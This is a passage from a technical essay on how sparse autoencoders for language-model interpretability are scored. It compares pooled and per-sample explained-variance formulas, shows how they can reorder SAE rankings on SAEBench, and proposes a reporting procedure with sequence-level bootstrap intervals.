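| K-means, 16,384 clusters | 3 | 1 | 90.20% | 87.40% | 0.778 |
| 100 components and 3,996 clusters | 3 | 101 | 95.39% | 94.07% | 0.777 |
| K-means, 4,096 clusters | 4 | 1 | 80.44% | 71.97% | 0.698 |
| K-means, 16,384 clusters | 4 | 1 | 82.61% | 75.09% | 0.698 |
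| 100 components and 3,996 clusters | 4 | 101 | 90.21% | 85.98% | 0.698 |

The ratio is practically constant within each layer. The same holds for the other hybrids in the logs, up to 200 components, even though the unexplained share in layer 4 falls from 28% to under 8% along the way. (With 500 components the unexplained share is so small that rounding swamps the ratio.)

Forgetting to subtract the mean produces this constant ratio, because it multiplies every pooled FVU at a layer by the same factor. Switching between pooled and per-sample averaging would do so only if plain k-means and a hybrid with 200 principal components distributed their errors over small and large tokens in the same proportions, which is unlikely. So the logs almost certainly record only the centring correction.

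The ratios also imply that the mean accounts for about 22% of the activations' average squared length in layer 3 and 30% in layer 4. A dictionary that always outputs the mean would therefore have scored about 22% and 30% on the original formula.

A reader who tried to reproduce the experiment got 60% of variance explained with the mean subtracted and 72% with Heimersheim's original formula. The unexplained shares are 40% and 28%, and their ratio is 0.70, the same as in layer 4.

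The corrected k-means scores run from 72.0% to 87.4%, the same range as in the final version. Centring therefore explains the whole drop in the clusters' scores, about 3 to 8 percentage points. The switch in averaging instead affected the SAEs' scores, which went from per-sample to pooled. Those scores probably rose substantially, because the correction favoured the SAEs and Heimersheim called the mismatched definition a major error and the missing mean a minor one.

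If so, the covariance identity implies that these SAEs have a higher relative error on tokens near the mean than on tokens far from it. This inference is indirect, but it concerns real SAEs and agrees in direction with the threshold argument for ReLU and JumpReLU designs.

The episode doesn't establish how clusters and SAEs compare when both have per-sample scores. Heimersheim posted a second chart that used SAEBench's definition for every method, and he didn't mention any change in the ranking. K-means could still do worse relative to the SAEs on that chart, since it optimises the pooled score.

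There are other reasons not to rely heavily on the experiment. He described it as a weekend project and suspected that the SAEs were weak. He also got 70% to 85% with clusters of random data, though he hadn't checked that code and told readers not to trust the figure. If that figure is right, a clustering score of 80% is little evidence of structure in the activations. The reader who had tried to reproduce the result on GPT-2 found about 87% for 3,072 clusters and 95% for an SAE with 32 active elements, but warned that these numbers were also provisional.

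### Roughly proportional scores

Heimersheim expected the choice of definition to have little effect on comparisons between SAEs because the two FVUs were roughly proportional. That proportionality held within each layer, but the ratio of the two FVUs differed between layers 3 and 4.

His condition, that an SAE must not do systematically better or worse near the mean, is enough to produce this pattern if "better" refers to squared error. When $e$ is unrelated to $w$, the average of $e/w$ is the average of $e$ times the average of $1/w$, so

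$$\frac{\text{FVU}_{\text{per-sample}}}{\text{FVU}_{\text{pooled}}} = \bar{w} \cdot \overline{1/w}.$$

The right side depends only on the activations, so it is the same for every SAE at a layer but can differ between layers, as in the plots. For the ten-token example, it is $81 \times 0.048$, or about 3.9.

Another explanation is possible. In the lognormal model the ratio is $\exp((1-g)s)$, so SAEs have proportional scores whenever they share an error exponent $g$, whether it is 0 or 0.8. Engels and colleagues found that a constant multiple of a small SAE's errors predicts a larger SAE's errors, which is consistent with a shared exponent, at least for SAEs of the same design. One could estimate the exponent from the ratio and the spread of token variance at a layer. For example, a ratio of 1.2 with $s = 0.5$ would give $g \approx 0.64$.

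Relative error must depend on token size at one or both layers, because otherwise the ratio would be 1 at both, and the two ratios differ. The SAEs in the plots seem to share a bias towards tokens of certain sizes, and a shared bias does not change their ranking.

Two definitions can be roughly proportional across a whole chart and still rank close competitors differently. An SAE's L0 and dictionary size strongly affect its FVU, so the points on a chart that includes many sparsities spread over a wide range, and a 5% deviation from the line would be hard to see. But researchers compare SAEs at the same L0, where the entire difference may be a few percent.

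The table below gives the chance that two SAEs swap places if the scatter of per-sample scores around the line is normally distributed on a logarithmic scale. The scatter values are made up for illustration.

| Lead on pooled FVU | Scatter of 1% | Scatter of 3% | Scatter of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 24% | 41% | 44% |
| 3% | 2% | 24% | 34% |
| 10% | Under 0.1% | 1% | 9% |

Deviations may also be systematic. If every TopK SAE sits slightly below the line and every ReLU SAE slightly above it, the per-sample score will favour TopK in every close comparison between the two types, and averaging over more SAEs won't remove this bias.

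The plots also cover only two layers of one model with 70 million parameters. The SAEs came from SAEBench's first release in December 2024, when Karvonen and colleagues still listed comparable JumpReLU and Gated SAEs as future work. They added Matryoshka SAEs only in the January 2025 release, which used Pythia-160M instead of Pythia-70M, so Heimersheim's plots can't include any. The plots may therefore leave out several of the designs whose error should depend most on token size. They also don't show what happens in larger models, where a few tokens with massive activations can determine most of the pooled score.

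### SAEBench's ranking of architectures

The January 2025 release is a much better set for comparing designs because Karvonen and colleagues trained seven kinds of SAE on identical data in the same order, at three dictionary sizes and six target L0 values from 20 to 640. Six of these kinds were described earlier. The seventh is p-anneal, a ReLU SAE whose sparsity penalty gradually changes during training from the L1 norm towards a count of active elements.

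For the largest dictionaries on Gemma-2-2B, with about 65,000 elements, the order of reconstruction quality at an L0 below 100 was:

1. BatchTopK
2. TopK
3. JumpReLU
4. Gated
5. Matryoshka
6. P-anneal
7. ReLU

Between 100 and 500, most designs performed about equally well, and only p-anneal and ReLU stayed clearly behind.

This order is based on loss recovered, so it would be the same if SAEBench had never computed an explained variance.

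For the same reason, it doesn't show how the designs rank on explained variance, which can differ from their ranking on loss, as it did for the residualised SAEs of Poduval and colleagues. The choice of average is most relevant to the top two places, held by BatchTopK and TopK, because per-sample scoring should shift the comparison towards TopK.

The explained-variance charts on Neuronpedia depend on the formula. The site lets users plot over 200 SAEs by L0 and a score of their choice, and Karvonen and colleagues list explained variance among the basic metrics. They describe it as the amount of variability in the data that the model captures, which would fit either definition. But when Heimersheim redrew his chart with the per-sample formula, it matched Neuronpedia's page. So at least in early 2025, someone who picked an SAE from the explained-variance chart for Pythia-70M was using the per-sample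 ranking.

The site also includes the Gemma Scope SAEs, which have dictionaries of up to a million elements. Karvonen and colleagues warn that these aren't directly comparable with their own SAEs because the training data, the number of training tokens and the length of the training texts all differ. These differences are a bigger problem than averaging, and using the same FVU formula would not make the comparison fair.

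A reversal on explained variance would probably not change SAEBench's main advice either. Matryoshka SAEs came fifth on loss recovered but did best on five of the eight metrics, mainly those that test whether an SAE detects and separates concepts. Gated SAEs did better than p-anneal on loss recovered but worse on feature absorption, a failure in which a general element stops firing on some inputs because a more specific one fires on them instead. A reversal would matter more for papers whose main evidence for a new design is a small gain on the sparsity-fidelity curve.

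### How to re-rank the suite

No published study appears to have ranked a whole suite of SAEs under both definitions, but the data needed to do so may already be public. SAEBench publishes one file of results per SAE in a dataset called `sae_bench_results`, which Chanin used to check his own evaluation pipeline. Its basic metrics include mean squared error and explained variance, so anyone with both values for each SAE could compare the two rankings without training or running any SAEs. Mean squared error can be used in place of pooled FVU because the two always rank SAEs identically on the same tokens.

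The first step is to find out which formula produced the explained-variance column. For each SAE $i$ at one layer, one divides the unexplained share by the mean squared error:

$$\kappa_i = \frac{1 - \text{explained variance}_i}{\text{MSE}_i}.$$

If the column is pooled, $\kappa$ is the same for every SAE, as the ratio was in Heimersheim's logs. It equals $1/\bar{w}$, or a fixed multiple of that if the code averages squared error over coordinates. The files then can't be used to answer the question, because the two rankings have to agree. If $\kappa$ varies by more than rounding can explain, the column isn't pooled, and the variation in $\kappa$ measures how far the scores are from being proportional.

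Suppose the column is per-sample and SAE 1 has the lower mean squared error. It loses on the per-sample score if

$$\frac{\kappa_1}{\kappa_2} > \frac{\text{MSE}_2}{\text{MSE}_1}.$$

An SAE with a 3% lead in mean squared error therefore falls behind another if its $\kappa$ is 4% higher. In the ten-token example, $\kappa$ is 0.0273 for dictionary A and 0.0139 for dictionary B. A's value is 97% higher, far more than enough to reverse its 11% lead.

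The SAEs also need to have the same L0. Karvonen and colleagues could set it directly only for the TopK family, and SAEs trained with a sparsity penalty sometimes missed their targets. This matters when scores are close, because under the formula Gao and colleagues fitted to their autoencoders, 10% more active elements would lower the error by about 1.4%. A fair test would plot a curve of error against L0 for each design, read off the values at an L0 of 20, 40 and 80, and do the same with the per-sample scores.

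Seven designs make 21 pairs, which gives 756 comparisons across six sparsities, three dictionary sizes and two language models, although these are not independent. Each group of 21 could be summarised with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that equals 1 when two orders are identical and falls by 2/21 for each pair that swaps, so three swaps would give 0.71. Listing the swapped pairs with their pooled leads would be more informative, because a swap between Gated and ReLU at a lead of 20% would be far more surprising than one between BatchTopK and TopK at a lead of 0.1%.

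Some swaps could be due to the particular text used. Resampling whole sequences and recalculating both scores each time would show how often a swap survives. (Resampling single tokens would understate the noise, since tokens from the same text tend to be similar.)

If the column is pooled, someone has to run the SAEs again, but the code for the comparison is short. In a script last updated in February 2025, Heimersheim calculates the squared error and variance for each of 100,000 test tokens, then combines the two lists in both ways. The script saves both scores for 44 combinations of method, layer and size, where every method is a clustering or a hybrid. Each method already has the interface that SAEBench requires of an SAE, so adapting the script to real SAEs should take little work.

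The test would need to be run both with and without the first token of each sequence. Heimersheim keeps all 128 positions of every text, so around 780 of the 100,000 test tokens are first tokens, and in a model with massive activations these few could decide the pooled ranking. Comparing the two runs would separate their effect from that of ordinary tokens, which is probably more relevant to SAEBench because it masks start markers.

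### How large a difference would count

Chanin's May 2026 audit helps in judging how much any reversal matters. In one part, he trained four SAEs with 32,768 elements each on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B: a BatchTopK and a Matryoshka SAE, each at $k = 50$ and $k = 100$. He scored them at 28 points during training and calculated a signal-to-noise ratio for each metric. The signal is the standard deviation across the SAEs' average scores, and the noise is how much an SAE's score fluctuates around its own smooth trend from one checkpoint to the next.

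| Metric | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 14.2 |
| Explained variance | 14.2 |
| Preservation of the model's output distribution (KL divergence) | 10.4 |
| Preservation of the model's loss (cross-entropy) | 8.4 |
| Concept detection on 113 datasets (sae-probes) | 5.4 to 6.6 |
| Automated interpretability | 1.8 |

Either the pooled or the per-sample formula could have produced the tie at the top, so the tie doesn't show whether the software had switched to the pooled formula by the time of the audit. Pooled scoring would produce a tie because it divides every mean squared error by the same constant, which shrinks the signal and the noise equally. Per-sample scores would also produce one if they were proportional to pooled scores, and Heimersheim had found that they were approximately proportional in Pythia-70M. In either case, the tie suggests that the choice of average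 made little difference to how these four SAEs compared.

The four Matryoshka variants, which Chanin trained from three random seeds each, are much more alike. A Matryoshka SAE is trained to reconstruct activations with the first part of its dictionary alone as well as with all of it, and the variants differed in how many such parts each training step used, from one to four. Mean squared error and explained variance ranked the variants in the same order for all three seeds, with the fewest parts first. This agreement across 18 pairwise comparisons would be evidence that the definition didn't affect the ranking only if explained variance was per-sample, because the pooled version is guaranteed to give the same order as mean squared error.

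Cosine similarity gives a less ambiguous check. It measures the angle between an activation and its reconstruction, ignoring their lengths, and evaluations normally average it over tokens with equal weights. If a reconstruction has the best possible length for its direction, then

$$\frac{e_t}{\lVert x_t \rVert^2} = 1 - \cos^2\theta_t,$$

where $\theta_t$ is that angle. Average cosine similarity is therefore a close relative of the uncentred per-sample score. It too gave the same order as mean squared error for every seed, so counting tokens equally does not seem to have changed this ranking. The test is an easy one, because SAEs of the same design probably have similar error exponents. It also leaves out centring, which is what gives tokens near the mean their large weight.

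So far, the choice of average looks minor compared with other causes of unstable rankings on SAEBench. Among the four Matryoshka variants, a different one came first for each seed on nine of the 34 metrics. If winners were random, this would happen on any given metric about 38% of the time. Rankings also differed between metrics, with an average rank correlation of 0.44 for the first set of SAEs and only 0.08 for the Matryoshka variants. Replacing explained variance with a probing metric should therefore produce a very different order, but nobody has yet documented a reversal between real SAEs from replacing one average with the other.

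For reconstruction scores, however, even a small effect of averaging could be noticeable. Suppose four SAEs have FVUs around 0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.03 between them. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 14.2, the noise is about 0.002, or 1% of the score. If the choice of average shifted one SAE's score by 2% relative to another's, the shift would be twice the noise, and a researcher who saw scores from only one of the two averages could easily mistake it for a real difference in quality.

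An error of that kind would also persist if the evaluation were repeated. As Chanin points out, a metric can be stable and discriminating and still measure the wrong thing. He compared nine of his scores for a Gemma Scope SAE with SAEBench's public files, and eight agreed to within 0.012, but explained variance wasn't among the nine. Adding it would be a quick way to detect a change of formula, as long as both evaluations use the same tokens.

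## Which score suits which purpose

Nobody has yet shown that a published ranking of SAEs depends on the choice of average, so researchers can choose a score by what it measures. The pooled score measures the share of a dataset's variance that a dictionary misses, while the per-sample score measures the relative error to expect on a random token. People also want a score that predicts how much the reconstructions will disturb the language model, but perhaps neither average does this very well.

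### The case for pooled FVU

Pooled FVU is a true fraction of variance, matches the standard $R^2$, and can't be inflated by tokens close to the mean. Because it ranks dictionaries in the same order as the usual training loss, it is the obvious score for tracking a training run or comparing an SAE with PCA or k-means.

A score's match with the training loss is weaker evidence of whether a dictionary is good, because it guarantees only that the score measures what training optimized. If the score is meant to match the loss, SAEs trained on vectors of length one, such as those of Gao and colleagues, should get an uncentred per-sample score.

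A better argument for the pooled score is that the model needs some of the tokens with large pooled weights. In LLaMA2-7B, a first token carries about 76% of the weight in a 128-token sequence, and setting its massive activations to zero makes the model stop working. If a dictionary reconstructed every token perfectly except the first, which it replaced with the dataset mean, its pooled explained variance would be about 24%, while its per-sample explained variance would be above 99%.

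A few extreme tokens can determine the size of a pooled score, as critics of pooling point out, but their effect on the ranking depends on their share of the squared error, which may be small. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* compares standard SAEs with SAEs that receive the first principal component separately, and splits the error outside that component by token length. The shares of squared error below are calculated from the paper's averages.

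| Model | Long tokens, share of all tokens | Their share of the standard SAE's squared error | Their share of the second SAE's improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1.4% | 0.6% | 16% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2.9% | 1.2% | 47% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 1.9% | 26% | 67% |

In GPT-2, ordinary tokens account for most of the difference between the two SAEs, even though the long tokens hold most of the variance. In Qwen, the long tokens account for two thirds of the difference, so the objection applies to Qwen.

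The GPT-2 score of 99.6% variance explained is still misleading as a description of a typical token. Pooled FVU was 0.0044, which implies an average token variance of about 129,000. If the first principal component mainly separates long tokens from ordinary ones, ordinary tokens have a variance of only about 6,000. Their average squared error was 576, so their relative error would be roughly 0.1, more than 20 times the pooled FVU.

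### The case for per-sample FVU

Someone who uses a dictionary to read individual tokens needs to know about that relative error of 0.1, because an excellent reconstruction of the first token doesn't help them learn which elements fire on the fortieth. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) gives a similar reason for scoring each instance separately, namely that the result doesn't depend on the activations' norm.

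Even when every token has equal weight, a few very poor reconstructions can dominate the average. Zaher and colleagues used a per-token ratio for the Gemma Scope SAEs but still worried that a few activations with unusually high norms would distort their statistics. So they used trimmed means, which leave out the most extreme values at both ends, and calculated L0 on the same remaining tokens.

*Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports the mean, the standard deviation and the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of every metric, so readers can see when a distribution is skewed. A median alone could look good even if the dictionary failed completely on 1% of tokens.

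It is also debatable how much errors on tokens near the mean should count. Dictionary A from the ten-token example has a relative error of 0.80 on the small tokens, so predicting the mean would have been almost as good. That is a serious failure if the model uses those small deviations from the mean and harmless if it doesn't, but per-sample FVU is the same in both cases.

### What normalisation layers do to an error

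Most modern language models normalise the residual stream before each attention block or MLP reads it. A common method, RMSNorm, divides the activation by its length:

$$\text{RMSNorm}(x) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{x}{\lVert x \rVert} \odot g,$$

where $g$ is a learned scale for each coordinate. Naihin and Stambler argue that the model therefore reads an activation's direction and largely ignores its length. An error of length 1 on a vector of length 10 turns it just as far as an error of length 10 turns a vector of length 100. For small errors, the squared change in direction is

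$$\left\lVert \frac{\hat{x}}{\lVert \hat{x} \rVert} - \frac{x}{\lVert x \rVert} \right\rVert^2 \approx \frac{\lVert \delta_\perp \rVert^2}{\lVert x \rVert^2} \le \frac{e}{\lVert x \rVert^2},$$

where $\delta_\perp$ is the part of the error at right angles to $x$. The right side is an error relative to the token's own size, which seems to favour dividing token by token.

However, the denominator is the squared length of the activation, not its squared distance from the mean. The argument therefore supports the uncentred per-sample score, which put dictionary A ahead of B in the earlier example with a large mean activation, whereas the centred one put B ahead. (The older LayerNorm does subtract a mean, but it is the mean of the token's own coordinates.)

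The residual stream complicates the argument further, because each block takes a normalised copy as input but adds its output to the original. Suppose two activations have lengths of 10 and 100, each with an error of 20% of its length, and the next block adds a vector of length 30 at right angles to both the activation and the error. The shorter activation grows to 31.6, and its error falls to 6% of the new length. The longer one grows to 104.4, and its error is still 19%, about three times the relative error of the shorter one. The effect on later layers therefore depends partly on absolute error, which is closer to what the pooled score measures.

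Errors in length matter for the same reason. If a reconstruction has the right direction but half the right length, the next block receives the correct input. Adding the block's output to the reconstruction then changes the direction of the sum twice as much as intended, at least when the output is small.

Naihin and Stambler tested their argument by swapping directions or lengths between random pairs of tokens. Swapping directions changed the model's output 219 times as much as swapping lengths, measured by KL divergence (how far one probability distribution is from another). But swapping directions also moves the activations much farther. Two perpendicular vectors of length $L$ are $\sqrt{2}L$ apart, whereas changing a vector's length by 10% moves it by $0.1L$. The squared distances differ by a factor of 200, so a ratio of about 219 might be unsurprising even if the model were equally sensitive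 to both. Swaps that move the activation equally far would be a fairer test.

Their SAEs provide some further evidence. Their standard SAE preserved the model's outputs almost as well as SAEs without the suspiciously long reconstructions they reported for large tokens, with scores of 0.984 to 0.985 on a scale where 1 is perfect. If the reported lengths are right, enormous errors in length had little effect on the model's outputs. Making the encoder less sensitive to length also stopped helping with concept detection in the deep layers of three models that use LayerNorm. In Qwen3-8B, it made sentiment detection slightly worse.

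### Which score better predicts damage

The best average for predicting damage depends on how harmful a unit of squared error is on tokens of different sizes. Suppose the harm per unit is proportional to $w^{-a}$. The average damage is then proportional to

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} w_t^{-a}\, e_t.$$

Pooled FVU predicts damage perfectly if $a = 0$, and per-sample FVU does if $a = 1$. In the ten-token example, dictionary A does less damage than B when $a$ is below 0.33 and more when it is above. One could estimate $a$ by replacing one token's activation at a time, measuring the change in the model's output, and checking how the change per unit of squared error varies with $w$. No published study appears to have done this, or to have tested both FVUs against loss on a set of dictionaries for the same activations.

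There is better evidence that the overall size of the error matters. Engels and colleagues split SAE errors into a part that a linear function of the activation can predict and a nonlinear remainder. They added each part back to the reconstructions at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and measured how much of the lost performance returned. Each part restored roughly as much as its size would suggest, though the linear part may have restored slightly more. This supports measuring error by its size but doesn't help choose between the averages, especially as the study left out most of the extreme tokens.

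An error's direction also matters. Wes Gurnee (2024) found that SAE errors changed GPT-2's predictions much more than random errors of the same length. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, reproduced this result but argued that the random errors were a poor baseline because they spread evenly over all directions, unlike real activations. When they chose random directions that matched the covariance of real activations, the errors generally changed predictions about as much as SAE errors did, though this varied by layer.

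They also describe end-to-end SAEs, which are trained to preserve the model's output, as having high squared error but low KL divergence. Reweighting tokens can't fix this mismatch, because both FVUs give errors of the same length on the same token equal weight, whatever their direction.

The closest thing to a direct test is a research log from early 2026, *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees*. It reports pooled $R^2$, the average ratio of error length to activation length, and the increase in loss for TopK SAEs in the middle layers of three Pythia models. With $k = 8$, the results were:

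| Model | Pooled $R^2$ | Average relative error (lengths) | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.810 | 0.506 | 63% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.907 | 0.485 | 67% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.961 | 0.574 | 73% |

Pooled $R^2$ reverses the correct order of the three models. The per-token ratio correctly puts the 410M model last but swaps the other two. In a similar run, the average token variance was 18 times as large in the 410M model as in the 70M model, while the squared error was less than four times as large, which explains the 410M model's higher $R^2$.

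Within the 410M model, the pooled score, $R^2$, ranked the SAEs better. From $k = 32$ to $k = 64$, $R^2$ rose from 0.974 to 0.979 and the increase in loss fell from 28% to 19%, but average cosine similarity fell from 0.919 to 0.901. Average cosine similarity, which weights samples equally, therefore ranked the two SAEs in the wrong order. Per-sample FVU also weights samples equally, but it might still have ranked them correctly because it is centred and counts errors in length.

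These SAEs were undertrained, with only 10 million tokens each. A follow-up, *Transport Geometry as a Testable Hypothesis?* (mongoobi, 2026), trained them for longer at $k = 8$, and by 50 million tokens the larger model was ahead on both $R^2$ and loss. The size of its lead still depended on the measure. Combining figures from the two posts, its pooled FVU was about 79% lower at 50 million tokens, but its increase in loss was only about 5% lower.

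mongoobi proposes weighting errors by the gradient of the loss, so that the model's own sensitivity would set the weights of both tokens and directions. The follow-up describes this test but has no results from it.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* suggests that pooled FVU is even less suited to comparing SAEs across models. The Qwen-2.5-7B SAEs had a pooled FVU 180 times lower than those for Gemma-2-9B, yet Qwen's loss rose 44% more than Gemma's. Across the paper's nine models, the rank correlation between pooled FVU and the increase in loss is −0.08. Leaving out the first principal component raises it only to 0.15.

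In all nine within-model comparisons, the SAEs that received the first principal component separately had both a lower pooled FVU and a smaller increase in loss. The two improvements often differed in size. In GPT-2, for example, FVU was 2% lower and the increase in loss was 8% smaller.

People can disagree about what counts as "damage". *ScopeSAE* (2026) proposes an SAE whose reconstructions lowered the model's next-token prediction loss but also moved its output distribution away from the original, with a KL divergence of 495, against 109 for a TopK SAE. Someone who wants to preserve the model's behaviour would prefer the TopK SAE, but someone who cares only about correct predictions might not. Anyone planning to run a model on reconstructions should therefore measure loss or KL divergence directly, and use FVU to help explain the result.

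### How to report the scores

Both FVUs come from the same two lists of numbers, $e$ and $w$, so reporting both takes almost no extra work. The following procedure would let readers see whether the choice of average matters.

1. Write out the formula, say whether it subtracts the dataset mean, and list the tokens left out. This catches mismatched definitions like the one in Heimersheim's clustering experiment. *Aligned Training* (2026) needs only a few lines to give its formulas for explained variance and loss recovered. The excluded tokens can matter just as much. In Qwen Scope, a public collection of SAEs, FVU outside the first principal component was 92 to 220 times total FVU at the layers tested. Removing the longest 0.8% of activations brought this ratio down to about 1.03.

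2. Give both scores for the same tokens, along with the increase in loss. A gap between the FVUs shows that relative error depends on token size. If there is no gap, relative error could still be high on both small and large tokens and low in between.

3. Sort the tokens by $w$ into ten equal groups and plot the average relative error in each. This shows which tokens cause the gap, and if the curves for two dictionaries cross, their ranking may reverse. The plot should divide each error by the token's own $w$, because the variance within a group can be tiny and produce scores like Naihin and Stambler's −184. The largest tokens may need a separate point, since those with massive activations can be far fewer than 10%. *Beyond Semantics* (2026) reports a simpler split for SAEs on 12 vision models. FVU was lower on outlier tokens than on all tokens in every case, and in one model it was 0.001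 against 0.116.

4. Compare dictionaries on the same tokens and at the same L0. Otherwise one may look better only because it had easier tokens or more active elements. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* matched L0 to within 2%, which by Gao and colleagues' formula leaves a difference in error of only about 0.3%.

5. Calculate a confidence interval for the difference between the dictionaries by resampling whole sequences. This shows whether a lead or a reversal could be due to the particular texts in the evaluation.

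The last step needs only a few totals per sequence, where `e1` and `e2` are the two dictionaries' squared errors and `r1` and `r2` their relative errors:

```
for each sequence, store: n, sum(e1), sum(e2), sum(w), sum(r1), sum(r2)

repeat 2,000 times:
    draw sequences with replacement (same draw for both dictionaries)
    add up the stored totals over the drawn sequences
    pooled_difference     = (total e1 - total e2) / total w
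    per_sample_difference = (total r1 - total r2) / total n

interval = 2.5th to 97.5th percentile of each difference
```

Resampling single tokens instead could make the intervals much too narrow. If the errors of tokens in the same 128-token sequence have a correlation of only 0.05, the true variance of the average is $1 + 127 \times 0.05 = 7.35$ times the single-token estimate, so the interval should be about 2.7 times as wide.

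Scoring both dictionaries on the same draw of texts makes the difference between their scores less noisy. Texts that are hard for one dictionary are usually hard for the other, and this shared difficulty cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Suppose each score has a standard error of 0.003 and the two scores have a correlation of 0.95. The standard error of the difference is 0.0009, but ignoring the correlation would give 0.0042. A lead of 0.003 is therefore fairly convincing, though it would look like noise if the correlation were ignored.

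*Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* resampled whole sequences but gave a separate interval for each SAE, and in the three-model comparison these intervals all overlapped. Intervals for the differences between SAEs might have been much narrower.

Even a narrow interval of this kind reflects only the choice of text, and training the same SAE from another random seed could also change its score. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* accounted for both in one experiment by resampling articles and training seeds together, with the same articles for every seed in each draw. The same method can check a suspected reversal between two designs. If the pooled and per-sample differences between them have opposite signs in nearly every draw, the choice of texts or seeds is unlikely to explain the reversal.
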